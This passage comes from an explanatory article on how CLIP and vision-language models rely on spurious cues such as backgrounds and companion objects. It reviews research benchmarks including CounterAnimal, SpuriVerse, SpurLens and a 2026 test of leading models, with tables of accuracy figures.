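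More data adds exceptions even if their share stays the same. A million platform pictures would include 200,000 without a train, which gives a network far more to learn from than 2,000. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that the harm from unbalanced training data shrinks as the collection grows but doesn't disappear.

More data seems to help only a little with unusual backgrounds. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each kind, they put the photographs with the easiest background in one group and those with the hardest in another. That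 model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The researchers then tested other CLIP models on the same set of photographs, which they named CounterAnimal. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the easy backgrounds to the hard ones for two sizes of network.

| Training pictures | Smaller network (ViT-B/16) | Larger network (ViT-L/14) |
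|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's own collection | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp, 1 billion, filtered for quality | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN, 2 billion, filtered for quality | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Training on five times as many LAION pictures reduced the loss by less than two points. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the model used to choose the backgrounds had trained on the smaller LAION set. Larger networks and stricter filtering helped more, but the largest network trained on two billion LAION pictures still lost 10.6 points.

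ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, the reverse of the result on earlier test sets. Both results depend on how researchers chose the test pictures. The earlier tests mostly targeted weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, whereas Wang, Lin and colleagues deliberately chose backgrounds that mislead CLIP. Neither result therefore establishes which kind of model relies more on spurious cues in general.

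### Cues found in CLIP

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, looked for accompanying objects that an early CLIP model relied on. A detector listed the objects in ImageNet's photographs, and a program compared CLIP's accuracy on photographs of each class with and without each object. People then judged whether the object belonged to the class.

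The largest gap was for baby pacifiers. Without a baby in the picture, CLIP's accuracy was 62 or 69 points lower, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, and it most often mistook the pacifier for a water bottle. Its accuracy was 45 points lower on can openers without a can and 19 points lower on erasers without a hand. CLIP seems to have missed these objects because a familiar cue was absent, as with the cartons that lacked a watermark, but nobody edited the photographs to rule out other causes.

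CLIP did avoid one well-known shortcut. It recognised hair colour in CelebA no less accurately for blond men than for other groups, although ordinarily trained classifiers do worst on blond men. Its results on Waterbirds depended on the version of CLIP. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

| CLIP version | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
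|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4 | 44.9 | 91.6 | 59.0 |
| ViT-L/14, a larger transformer | 99.3 | 90.2 | 55.6 | 34.0 |

The transformer has lower worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-50, 34.0% against 44.9%, but it depends less on the background. An unusual background lowers its accuracy by 9 points on landbirds and 22 on waterbirds, compared with 49 and 33 for the ResNet-50. Its main error is labelling too many birds as landbirds, even birds on water. Training a small part of each network further on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy to about 77% for the ResNet-50 and 90% for the transformer. In this training, CLIP's usual loss worked nearly as well as the loss that Yang, Nushi and colleagues had designed to separate birds from backgrounds.

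### How many of CLIP's errors come from the background

A drop in accuracy on an unusual background doesn't prove the background caused it. In CounterAnimal, for instance, the flamingos in the two groups also differ in pose, as Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter*. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) raises a similar objection.

Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for sorting CLIP's errors. It groups the patches of a picture by content, such as water and bird, and blocks CLIP from using each group in turn. It then measures how much the similarity between the picture and the predicted class falls. If the most influential patches lie mainly outside the animal, the error counts as background-driven.

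The CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with easy backgrounds and 46.6% of those with hard ones. But only 6.2% of the errors on easy backgrounds and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven. By these figures, background-driven errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method probably misses many errors caused by an absent cue. Suppose CLIP needs snow to recognise a polar bear, and labels one on grass "brown bear". The most influential patches may well be those that show the bear, because there is no snow to highlight. The program would then count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though adding snow would have corrected it. The low percentages are therefore good evidence that grass and water seldom cause errors by themselves, but weak evidence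 that CLIP can recognise objects without their usual background.

Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test, COVAR, using image-editing software to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. On these images, the same model's accuracy was on average 24 points lower than on the original photographs. Some classes showed almost no drop, while others fell by more than 50 points. Traces of the editing may account for some of the loss.

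Agarwal and colleagues then changed the objects' size, angle and position, and tested 18 versions of CLIP. Shrinking the object hurt performance most. In one large network trained on DataComp, it reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 32.6% and raised the share of errors driven by the background from 15.7% to 30.2%. Fatima and colleagues had found the same effect of size in ImageNet classifiers. Larger CLIP networks were more accurate, but the share of their errors driven by the background was not consistently lower. Agarwal and colleagues recommend more carefully selected training data, although its advantage is modest in their results. For a network of the same size trained on LAION, the background-driven share was 16.9% before shrinking and 35.5% after.

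*From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures that show a known cue without the object, including 50 cues from *Spurious Features Everywhere*. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling these pictures from real examples of the class, and larger versions of CLIP did better still. But CLIP had more trouble than the linear classifiers with words that have two meanings, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture.

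### SpuriVerse

Large vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, accept a picture and a question and write an answer. Nobody can list all the correlations in their training data, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the models' mistakes instead. They built their test in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests and got 11,225 wrong.
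2. GPT-4o then examined its errors for spurious cues and proposed 1,717 cases. Human annotators accepted 194 of them.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 pictures. The researchers kept the case if at least one model's accuracy was at least 30 points lower with the cue.

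In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the question is about the weather. If a model answers "sunny" without the umbrella and "rainy" with it, the umbrella probably caused the error. This process left 124 cues, each with its original picture and ten synthetic ones.

Step 5 is much better evidence than asking a model to explain its own mistake, but it is a lenient test. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without the cue still has about an 11% chance of showing a 30-point gap on ten pictures of each kind. Any of three models could show the gap, so some cases may have passed by chance. The test also includes errors that don't involve spurious cues in the sense used for the watch, such as a model mistaking a mannequin for a real person because the two look alike.

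The researchers tested 15 models. The table gives the accuracy of six of them in per cent, alongside their accuracy on randomly chosen questions from the same sources.

| Model | Original pictures | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
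| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

On the original pictures, all 15 models did worse than random guessing. GPT-4o's low score is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected questions it got wrong. But the other models' low scores suggest that they tended to choose the same wrong answers. The gap between the synthetic pictures and the other questions is harder to interpret, because the two sets may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the cue.

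Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed results. Warning them to identify and ignore possible spurious features helped more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%.

Yang, Lee and colleagues then trained two models further on some of the cues and tested them on others. The columns for unseen cues show accuracy on original pictures whose cues were left out of that training.

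| Further training on | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, other questions | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Other questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original pictures | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic pictures with cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic pictures and other questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

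The training carried over to unseen cues, and synthetic pictures worked best. The researchers conclude that models can learn to look past dominant cues in general. They suggest that accuracy on the other questions fell because the models had been using shortcuts to get some of those right.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned to reject the most tempting answer. A guessing rate of 40.7% implies that about 63% of the questions have two options, if the rest have four. A model that only rejected the tempting option would get every two-option question right and a third of the others, scoring about 75%, close to the models' 78% to 80%. This habit would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. It can't be the whole explanation, since after mixed training Qwen improved greatly on unseen cues while still answering 74.5% of the other questions correctly.

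### Objects without their usual companions

SpuriVerse consists mainly of false triggers. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) also tested for missing-cue failures like the one in the platform example. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggested cues that often appear with it, such as a street with a fire hydrant. A detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers asked the models whether the object was in the picture and compared their answers for the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking. For each object, they reported the cue that made the largest difference.

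The table shows how often three models reported the object, in per cent, on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object present, with companion | Object present, no companion | Object absent, with companion | Object absent, no companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

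Qwen3.5, a small model from 2026, missed about 3% of the objects when their companion was in view and 14% when it wasn't. Companions also caused false detections. A bird feeder led one model to detect a bird that wasn't there, much as feeders had led ImageNet classifiers to label images "hummingbird".

The gaps are larger than a typical companion would produce, because they come from the companion with the largest effect. The researchers still found them larger than the gaps from random rankings. As with the pacifiers, other differences between the photographs may also explain part of the gaps.

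Warning the models about companion objects reduced false detections but made them miss more real objects. When the researchers gave Llama-3.2 a list of possible spurious cues, its false detections with a companion in view fell from 11.0% to 4.8%, but its recognition of real objects without their companion fell from 84.7% to 63.2%. The list apparently made it answer "no" more often without improving its ability to find the object. Simple classifiers that used only the output of a vision encoder, with no language model, had gaps of a similar size, so part of the problem comes from how these models process images.

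### The best models in late 2026

The strongest models now answer most easy questions about pictures correctly, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, more than half of them with pictures. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. People scored 90.8% on the original question of each set.

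When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five models fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. A model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over all questions, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three combined.

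Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, but spurious cues didn't necessarily cause them. The largest categories were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A model may miscount the keys on a ring because they overlap, just as networks may fail on silhouettes because they can't assemble a shape. The error closest to a shortcut, which made up 8% of wrong answers, was answering the familiar version of a question, such as a riddle, whose details had changed. These percentages are approximate because another AI model assigned the causes. A second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

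When all 16 answers had to be right, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added only 3.1 points on visual tasks, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks. If a model misreads a picture at the start, further reasoning may only build on the mistake.

Newer tests change the picture to isolate one possible cause, which is that a model answers from patterns learned in training rather than from what is visible. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs original images with edited ones, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses pictures such as a pink tiger and a one-legged dog. These tests alter the object itself, whereas in the platform case the object is intact and the familiar watch is missing. SpurLens comes closer to the platform case, but the models tested with it are far weaker than the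 best ones of late 2026.
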